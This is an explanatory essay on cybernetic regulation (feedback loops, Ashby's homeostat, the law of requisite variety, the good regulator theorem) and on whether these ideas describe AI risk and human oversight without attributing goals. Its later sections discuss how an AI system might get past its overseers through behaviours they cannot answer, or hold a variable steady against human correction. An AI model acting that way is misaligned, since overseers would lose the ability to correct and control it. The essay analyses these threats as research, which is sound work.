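# Can dangerous AI behaviour be described as cybernetic regulation, without attributing goals?

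## What is a regulator, and how does negative feedback hold a variable steady?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its basic object is the regulator, a system whose actions keep some variable within a narrow range despite disturbances. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and the liver, pancreas and adrenal glands together regulate blood sugar. Engineers built regulators long before cybernetics became a subject of its own in the 1940s. Cybernetics described such systems by what they do, regardless of what they are made of.

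The usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is about goals. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the core worry as people unintentionally building an AI that pursues goals at odds with their own, and they add that researchers disagree considerably about how likely this is. Some of the doubt concerns the word "goal" itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of experiments on AI "scheming", objects that the findings often do not justify the talk of beliefs, preferences and goals that accompanies them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that the longer models reason and act, the more of their error comes from variation between runs rather than a consistent bias in one direction. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* drops goals from the argument altogether and bases its concern on the speed at which AI will increase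 human power. Describing AI as a regulator would keep more of the original argument. To call a system a regulator is to claim that it reliably holds something steady, which anyone can test by disturbing that thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar description of a chess program that moves towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays, and adds that nobody needs to assume the program "wants" to win.

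### A thermostat, worked through

Suppose a thermostat holds a room's temperature near a value called the set point by smoothly turning the output of an electric heater up and down. Let y be the deviation of the temperature from the set point. Let d be the disturbance, measured as the deviation the room would reach if the thermostat did nothing. On a cold night, d might be −10 degrees.

The thermostat measures y and responds with heat in proportion. The strength of the response, K, is the number of degrees by which the heater would lift the room for each degree of error. The heater therefore contributes −K·y, and the temperature settles where the two effects balance:

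y = d − K·y, and so y = d/(1 + K).

With K = 9, a 10-degree loss leaves the room 1 degree too cold. The heater then supplies 9 degrees of warmth, and the remaining 1-degree error keeps it running. With K = 99, the error falls to 0.1 of a degree. No finite K brings the error to zero, because the heater would supply no extra heat to a room exactly at its set point.

This is negative feedback, meaning action that depends on the measured deviation from the set point and reduces it. Engineers call K the gain. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the same rule in general form, as the gain times the difference between a reference value and the measured output. They apply it to language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. The thermostat needs no information about the cause of the cold,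 so it responds in the same way to an open window and a failed boiler next door if both produce the same error.

A regulator also does not need to store its set point anywhere. In James Watt's governor for steam engines, two spinning weights move apart as the engine speeds up, which closes the throttle. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the weights and the linkage, and no part of the device represents it as a number. *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the control of appetite similarly. Feedback is plainly at work there, but the textbook set point, comparator and error signal have only rough counterparts in the body. The essay points to the term "settling points" for such cases.

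### How feedback fails

The formula gives the error at which the loop comes to rest. Some loops never come to rest. Suppose that a controller reads the error once a minute and makes a change that removes a fraction k of it. Each error is then 1 − k times the last one:

y(t+1) = (1 − k)·y(t).

The error shrinks towards zero only if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. When k is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. When k is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots every time, but by less and less. When k is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error before it.

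Now let the reading be one minute old. The rule becomes

y(t+1) = y(t) − k·y(t−1),

and the stable range shrinks to k between 0 and 1. (The solutions are built from the roots of x² − x + k = 0. Once k exceeds ¼ the roots are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings grow when k passes 1.) The sequences below start from a room that was at its set point until a disturbance moved it by 8 degrees.

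| k | Reading | Error in successive minutes, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | current | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 |
| 1.5 | current | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.13 |
| 2.5 | current | 8, −12, 18, −27, 41, −61, 91 |
| 0.5 | one minute old | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 |
| 1.5 | one minute old | 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |

A correction of 1.5 settles the prompt loop in a few minutes and wrecks the late one.

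The two constants are connected, which limits how small the error can get. If a room covers 1 per cent of the remaining distance to its balance temperature every minute, its deviation from the resting value shrinks by the fraction k = 0.01·(1 + K) per minute, so the loop is stable for any K below 199. If the thermostat's reading is a minute old, K has to stay below 100. With the same 10-degree loss, a thermostat using a current reading can reduce the resting error to about 0.05 of a degree, while one using a minute-old reading can reduce it only to about 0.1. Close to either limit, the oscillation takes a very long time to fade.

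Correcting in the wrong direction is worse than correcting too strongly. If k is negative, every correction adds to the error. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) gave the example of a thermostat set at 37 °C when the temperature has been displaced to 40 °C. If the thermostat works, one can predict that the temperature will stay between, say, 36 and 40 °C. If it was assembled with a component reversed, the temperature keeps moving away from 37 °C, and one cannot predict a limit without other facts, such as the melting point of the solder.

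*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), the paper that founded cybernetics, already describes the growing oscillation. Its example is a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly, the light turns it back with a stronger stimulus; if that movement overshoots too, the swings widen until the machine misses. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compare the machine with a patient whose cerebellum is diseased. The patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the patient swings the hand more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and spills the water. From this similarity, they suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

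### The classification of 1943

The paper grew out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who had tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to predict where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback. Governors and thermostats were old technology by then. On Pickering's account, cybernetics began by generalising the idea as far as possible, so that one analysis would cover machines, animals and deliberate human action. Much of the ambition to generalise came from Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist.

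"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour by what an outside observer can detect, leaving internal structure aside. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its response. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, tends towards no final condition. Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A frog's strike at a fly is probably too fast for feedback, because nerve impulses would not have time to travel from eye to brain to muscle before the movement ends.

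Behaviour with feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's behaviour is called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

The authors also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their example of the frog. They seem to mean that some signal from the goal has to arrive, at least before the strike. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the error, the difference between the present state and the final one. Philosophers still dispute whether this removed purpose from the description or only redefined it. Either way, the mechanism described is the same feedback loop as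 a thermostat's.

### Essential variables and the homeostat

Ashby called the variables an organism has to hold steady its essential variables. They are so closely tied to survival that the animal dies if they leave certain limits. For example, a man will soon be dead if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but he is none the worse if his hair goes from four inches to one. Ashby argued that one can find these variables by experiment, by starting the animal from many different states and seeing which large displacements fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different.

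In one of Ashby's examples, blood sugar should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose, and appetite increases. When it rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the kidneys excrete the surplus. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and he applied this definition to learned behaviour as well as to glands. A cat that moves closer to a dying fire and away from a blazing one is adapted with respect to its skin temperature, unlike a kitten that walks into the flames.

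Unlike the kitten, an ordinary regulator does not learn. Ashby's example is an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons to counter each roll. If the ailerons are connected in reverse, the same device increases every roll and keeps doing so. Ashby wanted a mechanism that would change its own connections in such a case, so he built one, which he called the homeostat.

Ashby's homeostat consists of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current that depends on its magnet's deviation from the centre, and the currents it receives push its own magnet. Depending on the sign and size of these connections, the four magnets either settle at the centre or run away to the side. So far this is ordinary feedback with many interlocking loops. But each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, each with a different connection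 value, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The switch stays where it is while the magnet is near the centre. When the magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes, and the switch steps from position to position until the magnet comes back. Together, the four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. The machine has no rule for choosing among them, and simply steps through them until it reaches one under which the magnets return.

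Ashby tested the machine by letting a single unit feed back into itself and then reversing the polarity of the connection, which made the loop unstable. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time the first three switch positions failed and the fourth worked. When he then pushed the magnet aside by hand, it went back to the centre. With two units coupled, the machine recovered from a first reversal after one step of the switch and from a second after three.

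Ashby calls this property ultrastability. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) describes it as a double feedback, in which one loop runs between the organism and its surroundings, and another runs from the essential variables to the parameters that govern the first loop. The second loop acts only when the first has failed, so the aeroplane with crossed ailerons has to roll a long way before the machine tries new settings, and it may roll further while the machine tries ones that do not work. Ashby also points out that stability gets harder to achieve as the number of interacting variables grows, which makes a blind search less likely to succeed.

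Wang and colleagues apply the two-loop design to language-model agents. Their fast loop keeps an agent on its task, for instance by repeating the task description, and their slow loop revises the description when the fast loop keeps failing. They credit the idea to Ashby, but it differs from the homeostat, whose second loop changes how the magnets respond without changing the 45-degree limit. Their slow loop changes the limits, and with them what the system holds steady. A claim that a system regulates a particular variable would still be true after the homeostat's kind of change, but might not be after theirs.

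### The formal definition

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains a definition that covers all of these machines and animals. Conant and Ashby credit its outline to work that Gerd Sommerhoff published in 1950. The definition uses five sets. D contains the disturbances, R the events in the regulator, S the events in the rest of the system, and Z all possible outcomes. G, the good set, is the part of Z that counts as success. In their example, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. D covers the angle of the bird's flight, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. S covers the dynamics of the bird and gun, R the variables in the hunter's brain, and G every outcome in which the shot hits the bird.

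Three functions connect the sets. A disturbance d produces an event φ(d) in the system and an event ρ(d) in the regulator, and the two together produce an outcome ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)). The regulator is good if and only if

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every d in D.

The sets need not consist of numbers, and the definition does not require responses to be smooth or proportional. For the thermostat, D could contain every heat loss or gain of up to 10 degrees, and G could contain every temperature within 1 degree of the set point. A thermostat with K = 9 then just qualifies, but one with K = 8 does not, because its error can reach 1.1 degrees.

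Conant and Ashby mention two other criteria of success, a small root-mean-square deviation and low entropy in the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. They adopt entropy, which measures how widely the outcomes scatter and works even for outcomes that can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. However, entropy does not depend on the good set, so a hunter who misses every pheasant by exactly the same margin has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

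Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, applies the entropy test to a buyer choosing between two water-baths. The buyer exposes both to similar disturbances for a day and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no information about the disturbances. How close a regulator can come to this depends on its range of responses. A tortoise's shell also does well by this test, since it reduces the effect of all kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing. Ashby compares it with a fencer who wears no armour and parries. Only the fencer is a regulator in the sense of a system whose actions counter disturbances, because the shell takes no action.

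The 1970 definition treats each disturbance as a single episode with a single outcome. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adapts it to systems that keep running over time. The agent and its environment form one coupled system, and the good set G is a set of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty region that the coupled system never leaves once inside. Ashby had defined stability in almost the same way. Under both the 1970 and 2025 definitions, the person applying the definition chooses the good set. Ashby wrote in 1956 that people must know which states are acceptable before they can discuss regulation.

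### Acting on the error and acting on the cause

A thermostat responds only once the room has begun to cool. This is error-controlled regulation, which acts after the variable has started to deviate. Cause-controlled regulation senses the cause of a disturbance and acts before the variable deviates.

Conant and Ashby use a cow to explain the difference between correcting an error and acting before one occurs. When the cow's blood temperature falls, an error-controlled reflex centred in the brain increases heat production in the muscles and liver. But if a stream of ice-cold air is driven past a cow with a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain, the recorder shows a rise with no fall before it, because the skin has detected the cold and the body has started to produce heat in advance. The reflex is only a reserve. Ashby notes that shivering can start from an actual drop in body temperature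 or from the mere sight of something that will bring cold.

Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their reason is that an error-controlled regulator receives its information about the disturbance through the very variable that it is supposed to keep still. If the variable never moved, the regulator would receive nothing and do nothing. The thermostat equation has the same consequence: d/(1 + K) is zero only when d is zero. Now give the heater a sensor for the heat loss itself, and let it respond with −c·d. The deviation becomes

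y = (1 − c)·d,

which vanishes when c is exactly 1.

In a real house c would be slightly wrong. At c = 0.9 the 10-degree loss again leaves an error of 1 degree, nothing in the arrangement corrects it, and a disturbance for which there is no sensor gets through in full. An error-controlled regulator needs no list of possible causes. Its remaining error is also less stubborn than the equation suggests, since engineers can let the correction build up for as long as any error lasts, and under a steady disturbance this brings the error to zero in the end. "Inferior" is therefore fair as a comparison of the best result that each method could reach, and misleading about how each copes with surprises. The two also combine well. With both responses at once the deviation is

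y = (1 − c)·d/(1 + K),

so that c = 0.9 and K = 9, each of which leaves 1 degree when used alone, together leave 0.1.

A cow has both error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation of its blood temperature. When the cause-controlled part works well, cold air barely changes the blood temperature, so the evidence of regulation is in the muscles and liver.

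## How much can a regulator control?

A cow in a cold wind can make more heat and lose less of it, but once it has done both as much as its body allows, its blood cools. Every regulator has a limited range of responses, whatever it senses and however early it acts. Ashby's law of requisite variety uses that range to set a bound on how well a regulator can do. Variety is the number of distinct states something can take, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A switch with two positions has a variety of 2, or 1 bit.

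People often cite the law to argue that humans cannot control an AI system that can do far more things than they can respond to, because humans have a limited number of responses and can give them only so fast. The law is a theorem with a short proof, but it depends on a condition, and the argument fails when that condition is not met.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby sets the law up as a game between two players, D and R. They use a table with a row for every disturbance and a column for every response. D picks a row, then R sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the two cross is the outcome, and R wins if the outcome is in the good set.

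Some tables make the game too easy for R, so Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column. If R gives the same response every time, different disturbances then lead to different outcomes. To keep the outcome the same, R has to change its response whenever D changes the disturbance.

Suppose a pointer should rest at 0 on a circular dial with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. There are twelve possible disturbances, and each leaves the pointer at a different position (one leaves it at 0). The regulator can make one of three responses, turning the pointer back by 0, 4 or 8 positions.

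| Position after the disturbance | Turn back 0 | Turn back 4 | Turn back 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | **1** | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | **2** | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | **3** | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | **0** | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | **1** | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | **2** | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | **3** | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | **0** |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | **1** |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | **2** |
| 11 | 11 | 7 | **3** |

With the choices in bold, the pointer always finishes at 0, 1, 2 or 3. No other set of choices would leave fewer than four outcomes. To see why, take any one outcome, such as position 0. It appears at most once in each column, so each response can bring at most one disturbance to it, and three responses can bring at most three. Twelve disturbances therefore need at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. In general, if |D| is the number of disturbances and |R| the number of responses,

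number of outcomes ≥ |D|/|R|.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The disturbances have a variety of log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits and the responses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcomes. Ashby summarised this as "variety can destroy variety".

A regulator may do worse than the bound. If the three responses turned the pointer back by 0, 3 or 6 positions, at least six outcomes would remain. The bound also doesn't determine which outcomes remain. Turning back by 0, 1 or 2 positions can reduce the outcomes to four, but these are positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, spread around the dial. If the good set consists of positions 0 to 3, this regulator fails, while the one in the table succeeds with the same variety. Enough variety is therefore necessary for good regulation but does not guarantee it.

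### The entropy form

Counting ignores how often each disturbance occurs. Ashby's other form of the law uses entropy, the measure of scatter that Conant and Ashby later adopted as their criterion of success. Write H(Z|R) for the entropy that remains in the outcome, on average, once one knows the response. Under any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(Z|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

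H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The first step holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. The equality comes from writing the joint entropy of D and R both as H(D) + H(R|D) and as H(R) + H(D|R). The last step drops H(R|D), which is never negative and is zero when the regulator follows a fixed rule. For the dial, with all twelve disturbances equally likely, the result is again 2 bits.

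The two forms can suggest very different conclusions when some disturbances are rare. Suppose the pointer stays at 0 nine times in ten and the other eleven disturbances share the remaining tenth equally, so that H(D) falls to about 0.8 bits. Three responses can carry up to 1.58 bits, so a designer who compared only these two figures might conclude that perfect regulation was possible. But the counting form still requires four outcomes, and some of the rare disturbances will get through, which matters when a danger is rare and severe.

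### Regulators as channels

Ashby noticed that his law matched a theorem in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon showed that a correction channel, an extra line carrying information about the errors in a noisy message, can remove no more noise than the amount of information it carries. In Ashby's version, the disturbance is the noise, the regulator is the correction channel, and the message is a constant, because successful regulation keeps the outcome at one value. A regulator's capacity to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

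This allows the law to be applied to rates. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. Together these carry about 6.3 bits per second. If that is normally enough to keep the ship safe, then the gusts, traffic and shoals the crew must counter normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits per second.

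In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in total. The general's ten signallers can bring in only 576,000 bits a day altogether, which is too few for complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence, complete regulation would be impossible, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

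Researchers in control theory later derived the entropy form independently, according to *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015). Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related bound that does without Ashby's condition. They compare a controller that looks at the system before acting with one that does not. Let ΔH_open be the most entropy that any single action can remove from the system when the controller chooses it without looking. Let I(X;C) be the information, in bits, that the controller obtains about the system's state X. Then the entropy that a controller can remove by looking first satisfies

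ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The measurement reduces the controller's uncertainty by I(X;C) on average. The action it then picks is still one of the available actions, so it removes at most ΔH_open more. Each bit of measurement therefore increases the total reduction by at most one bit.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without measuring the state, the controller cannot make it any more certain, so ΔH_open is zero. If it measures first, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the state always ends up as 0. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. But a controller that could reset the system to 0 from either state would not need to measure it. In some chaotic systems, by contrast, every available action spreads the possible states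 further apart. If each action doubles the spread, the controller has to gain at least one bit per step just to stop the spread from growing.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes Touchette and Lloyd's theorem as a bound on one-step control, which Delvenne and Sandberg later extended to other measures of cost. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd left controllers with memory, learning and adaptation to future work. Their theorem is therefore safer to apply to a single intervention than to a long contest between two learning systems.

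### When the condition fails

Resetting a system breaks Ashby's condition, because one response leads to the same outcome from different starting points. Ashby had already given a table of this kind, with five disturbances and four responses. Two of the responses, β and γ, are enough to show the effect:

| Disturbance | Outcome under β | Outcome under γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a |
| 2 | d | a |
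| 3 | a | a |
| 4 | b | a |
| 5 | a | b |

If the target is outcome a, the regulator can play γ against the first four disturbances and β against the fifth. Two responses therefore reduce five disturbances to a single outcome, whereas the counting formula gives a minimum of three, since 5/2 = 2.5. The table itself absorbs most of the variety here, much as thick walls keep out most of the weather before the thermostat does anything.

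Ashby adjusts the formula for such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, each response can bring k disturbances to it, so

number of outcomes ≥ |D|/(k·|R|).

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, likewise subtracts a constant K for "buffering". Other summaries omit the condition. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, states the law as a claim that only the complexity of the controlling mechanism can reduce the variety in outputs. This is false in Ashby's table, where a regulator that always plays γ reduces five disturbances to two outcomes.

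Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argues that requisite variety is "a limited tautology" rather than a general law. Dewhurst writes that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. Dewhurst accepts that it offers one strategy among others.

Ashby would have agreed with some of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. He also called it trite in simple cases, such as that of a press photographer who needs a camera with twenty settings to deal with twenty different combinations of light and distance. The law can still be useful. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a set of notes on his work, describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

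Dewhurst's complaint about how people apply the law is harder to answer. Ashby suggested, for example, that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that this remained to be tested. It does need testing, because the proof covers only tables that meet the condition, and only evidence about Germany could show that it resembled one. It might not have, since a dictator's subordinates may carry out one short order in thousands of different local circumstances with the same result.

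### Does the law show that people cannot control more capable AI?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) presents requisite variety as one of many impossibility results that count against controlling advanced AI. It argues that a superintelligence would face nearly unlimited possibilities in the real world and would need an equally wide range of responses to handle them all safely. It would therefore have to be able to create new knowledge. But nobody could restrict what it produces without removing the variety that safety requires, so people could not control a system that had enough variety to be safe.

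The paper also quotes a 1958 article in which Ashby applied the law to intelligence. He observed that people taking intelligence tests have to select the right answers from a larger set of possible ones. The law limits selection, so a person's intelligence cannot exceed their capacity as a channel.

A simpler version of the argument makes people the regulator and AI the source of the disturbances. According to *The Queen's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, the law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". A commenter asked how this followed, and guessed that a more capable system has more moves available than its human regulators. This version applies even if the AI isn't hostile. Suppose the system is completely honest and refers every doubtful decision to a human team. As it takes on more work, the decisions arrive faster and vary more, but the team answers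 no faster. If every kind of decision needs its own answer, the team will eventually get some wrong.

That conclusion is correct if its condition holds. Human capacity is small. Ashby's 1958 article allows that a team of n people might have n times the capacity of one person, but only if it is efficiently organised. Rules and habits can reduce capacity further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates the responses a system could make in principle from those it can make as configured, and applies the law only to the latter.

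But an overseer only has to match the behaviour that needs a response, not everything an AI system can do. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, states the law more carefully than most, saying that the regulator must match the variety "that must be compensated". Suppose 1,000 agents take 20 actions an hour each, and a person can review one action every 30 seconds. Reviewing all 20,000 actions each hour would take about 167 people. If only 40 of those actions need more than permission to go ahead, one person could handle them in 20 minutes.

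Something still has to find the 40. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, reports that practitioners are moving towards a division of labour in which machines absorb the variety and people set the boundaries. The machine that sorts the actions then becomes part of the regulator, and the overseers inherit its mistakes. The main difficulty is now the reliability of the sorting, which the law does not cover, rather than the number of human responses.

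*On Controllability of AI* also treats variety in an AI system's outputs as if it were variety in what happens to people. Ashby explained why the two can differ. A driver on a winding lane constantly turns the steering wheel so that the distance between the car and the verge hardly changes. Similarly, an AI system could produce endless new designs for bridges that all stay up.

The overseer may need to hold only a coarse variable steady. Suppose a room can lose or gain up to 10 degrees, a range of 20 degrees. If its temperature has to stay within 1 degree of the set point, each heater setting can handle a 2-degree band of disturbances, so the heater needs at least ten settings. If the temperature may vary by 5 degrees either way, two settings are enough. One of Ashby's exercises has the same structure. A butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner, and each drinks only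 certain things. Sherry suits two of them and gin the third, so he needs only two bottles to be prepared for any of the three.

A coarse variable is useful only if the overseer can observe it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a legal requirement can be regulated only if it is measurable, some channel senses it, and the reading feeds a decision rule that leads to an intervention. "The agents have done nothing illegal" is coarse enough for a human team to hold steady, but it may not be measurable. The paper also argues that a one-off audit cannot be the only check on agents that keep producing new behaviour, and describes this as an application of the law of requisite variety rather than a proof.

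People can also reduce variety at its source, which they can't do with the weather. They can block an AI system's internet access, limit it to a fixed list of tools, or require outputs that a person can check. Each restriction removes rows from the table. *The Queen's Dilemma* notes in a footnote that limiting a system to plans people can verify conflicts with the pressure to perform well. The developers of a restricted system would therefore have a constant incentive to relax the limits.

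A working off switch leads to the same outcome whatever the AI was doing, so it violates Ashby's condition, just as resetting a two-state system does. Overseers who have one need only enough information to decide whether to turn the AI off. Counting human responses can't show whether the switch will keep working or whether overseers will use it before the harm is done, because both depend on the particular systems and institutions.

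A passage in Ashby's book points in the opposite direction from the pessimistic argument. In one of his tables, the regulator can produce any of three outcomes, whatever the disturbance. Ashby adds a controller, C, who tells the regulator which outcome to aim for. C has complete control over the result without knowing anything about the disturbances, and needs only enough variety to choose one outcome out of three. Someone who sets a thermostat is in the same position. A more capable regulator gives C more control, provided that it obeys. Ashby assumes that it does, but the dispute about advanced AI is largely about whether it would.

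The pessimists' stronger argument concerns which behaviours an AI system produces rather than how many. A strong chess player has the same legal moves available as a beginner, and probably makes less varied ones because the bad moves drop out, but is hard to beat because of the moves that remain. Likewise, an AI system can get past its overseers without having more variety than they do, if it often produces the few behaviours for which they have no response. Training could make those behaviours common if it rewarded results and the overseers' checks made those results harder to achieve. The entropy form would be misleading here, because a gap in the overseers' responses that looked negligible when the behaviour was rare would matter once training had made it common.

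The law also applies when an AI system is the regulator and human attempts at correction are the disturbances. The system could hold a variable steady only if it had a suitable response to every correction that its surroundings did not already absorb. This does not establish that a regulator will tend to gather resources, because a shortage of responses does not by itself cause a system to acquire more.

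## Must a successful regulator contain a model of what it regulates?

An AI system that countered every human attempt to correct it might need to predict the people involved, besides having enough responses. If regulation always required a model of the source of the disturbances, anyone who saw a system hold something steady against people's efforts could conclude that it contained a model of those people. A system that can predict people is better placed to deceive or get around them. The observer would therefore have found a dangerous capacity from behaviour alone, without looking inside the system or deciding what it wants.

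Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper is titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", but it proves something much weaker. Later authors have established parts of the title's claim under stricter conditions. These results are easy to confuse because they use "model" in different senses. Even within AI research, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since people use the term for learned simulators, video generators and programs that predict the effects of actions.

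### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose state S varies at random, with fixed probabilities. The regulator produces a response R to each state, possibly selected at random from several, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as low as the system allows.

Their lemma is that, in any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator might make lead to the same outcome. To see why, suppose that in some state a regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2. It could respond a little more often in the way that leads to whichever outcome is already more common overall, and a little less often in the other way. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. For example,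 two outcomes with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent have an entropy of 0.97 bits, but at 70 and 30 per cent the entropy falls to 0.88 bits.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity and remove it by keeping just one response for each state. What remains is a function h from states to responses:

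R = h(S).

According to the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because this function maps the system's states to the regulator's responses. They concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models in this sense, but they still conclude that the brain must model its environment.

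Two small examples show how little the function h may contain. In both, S has three equally likely states. In the first, the outcome is the sum of the state and the response, modulo 3 (so 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1).

| State | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | **0** |
| 2 | 2 | **0** | 1 |

With the responses in bold, the outcome is always 0, so its entropy is zero. Each state has a different response, so anyone who sees the response can work out the state. The regulator could also hold the outcome at 1 or 2, but it would again need a different response for every state.

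The second example changes only the column for response 0.

| State | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | **0** | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | **0** | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always gives response 0 is now optimal. It is also as simple as Conant and Ashby require, since a constant is a function of S, but its "model" holds no information about the system. The mirroring regulator from the first table still works here, so an observer who saw only the unchanging outcome could not tell which regulator had produced it.

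The difference lies in the condition behind the law of requisite variety, that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Where it holds, the first steps of the law's entropy form give H(Z) ≥ H(S|R), with the state in place of the disturbance. Since H(S|R) is H(S) minus the information I(R;S) that the response carries about the state,

I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z).

In the first table, the response must carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is all the information there is about S. The inequality applies to every regulator, including those that are neither optimal nor simple. It therefore comes closer than the 1970 theorem to the claim in the 1970 paper's title, although it follows from Ashby's older law. It still requires only that the responses match the states, as a mirror's reflections could.

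### Objections to the theorem

In 2016, the mathematician John Baez questioned whether the paper proves its main claim. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, cites Baez's complaint that the paper defines "model" and "good" loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the headline claim. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading on any mathematics paper Wentworth has seen.

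Wentworth's main objection is that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state S. A regulator that passes S on as its response would then count as a model of S, however complicated the system. Wentworth makes the theorem less trivial by instead giving the regulator other data X, from which it could work out S. The proof still holds, and the simplest optimal regulator now ignores everything in X that is irrelevant to S. This regulator must behave like one that reconstructs S, but it need not reconstruct S internally.

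Harwood (2024) reaches a similar verdict in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Harwood thinks the result is "a pretty neat theorem about random variables and entropy", but doesn't find it useful as a theorem about models, partly because of the constant regulator.

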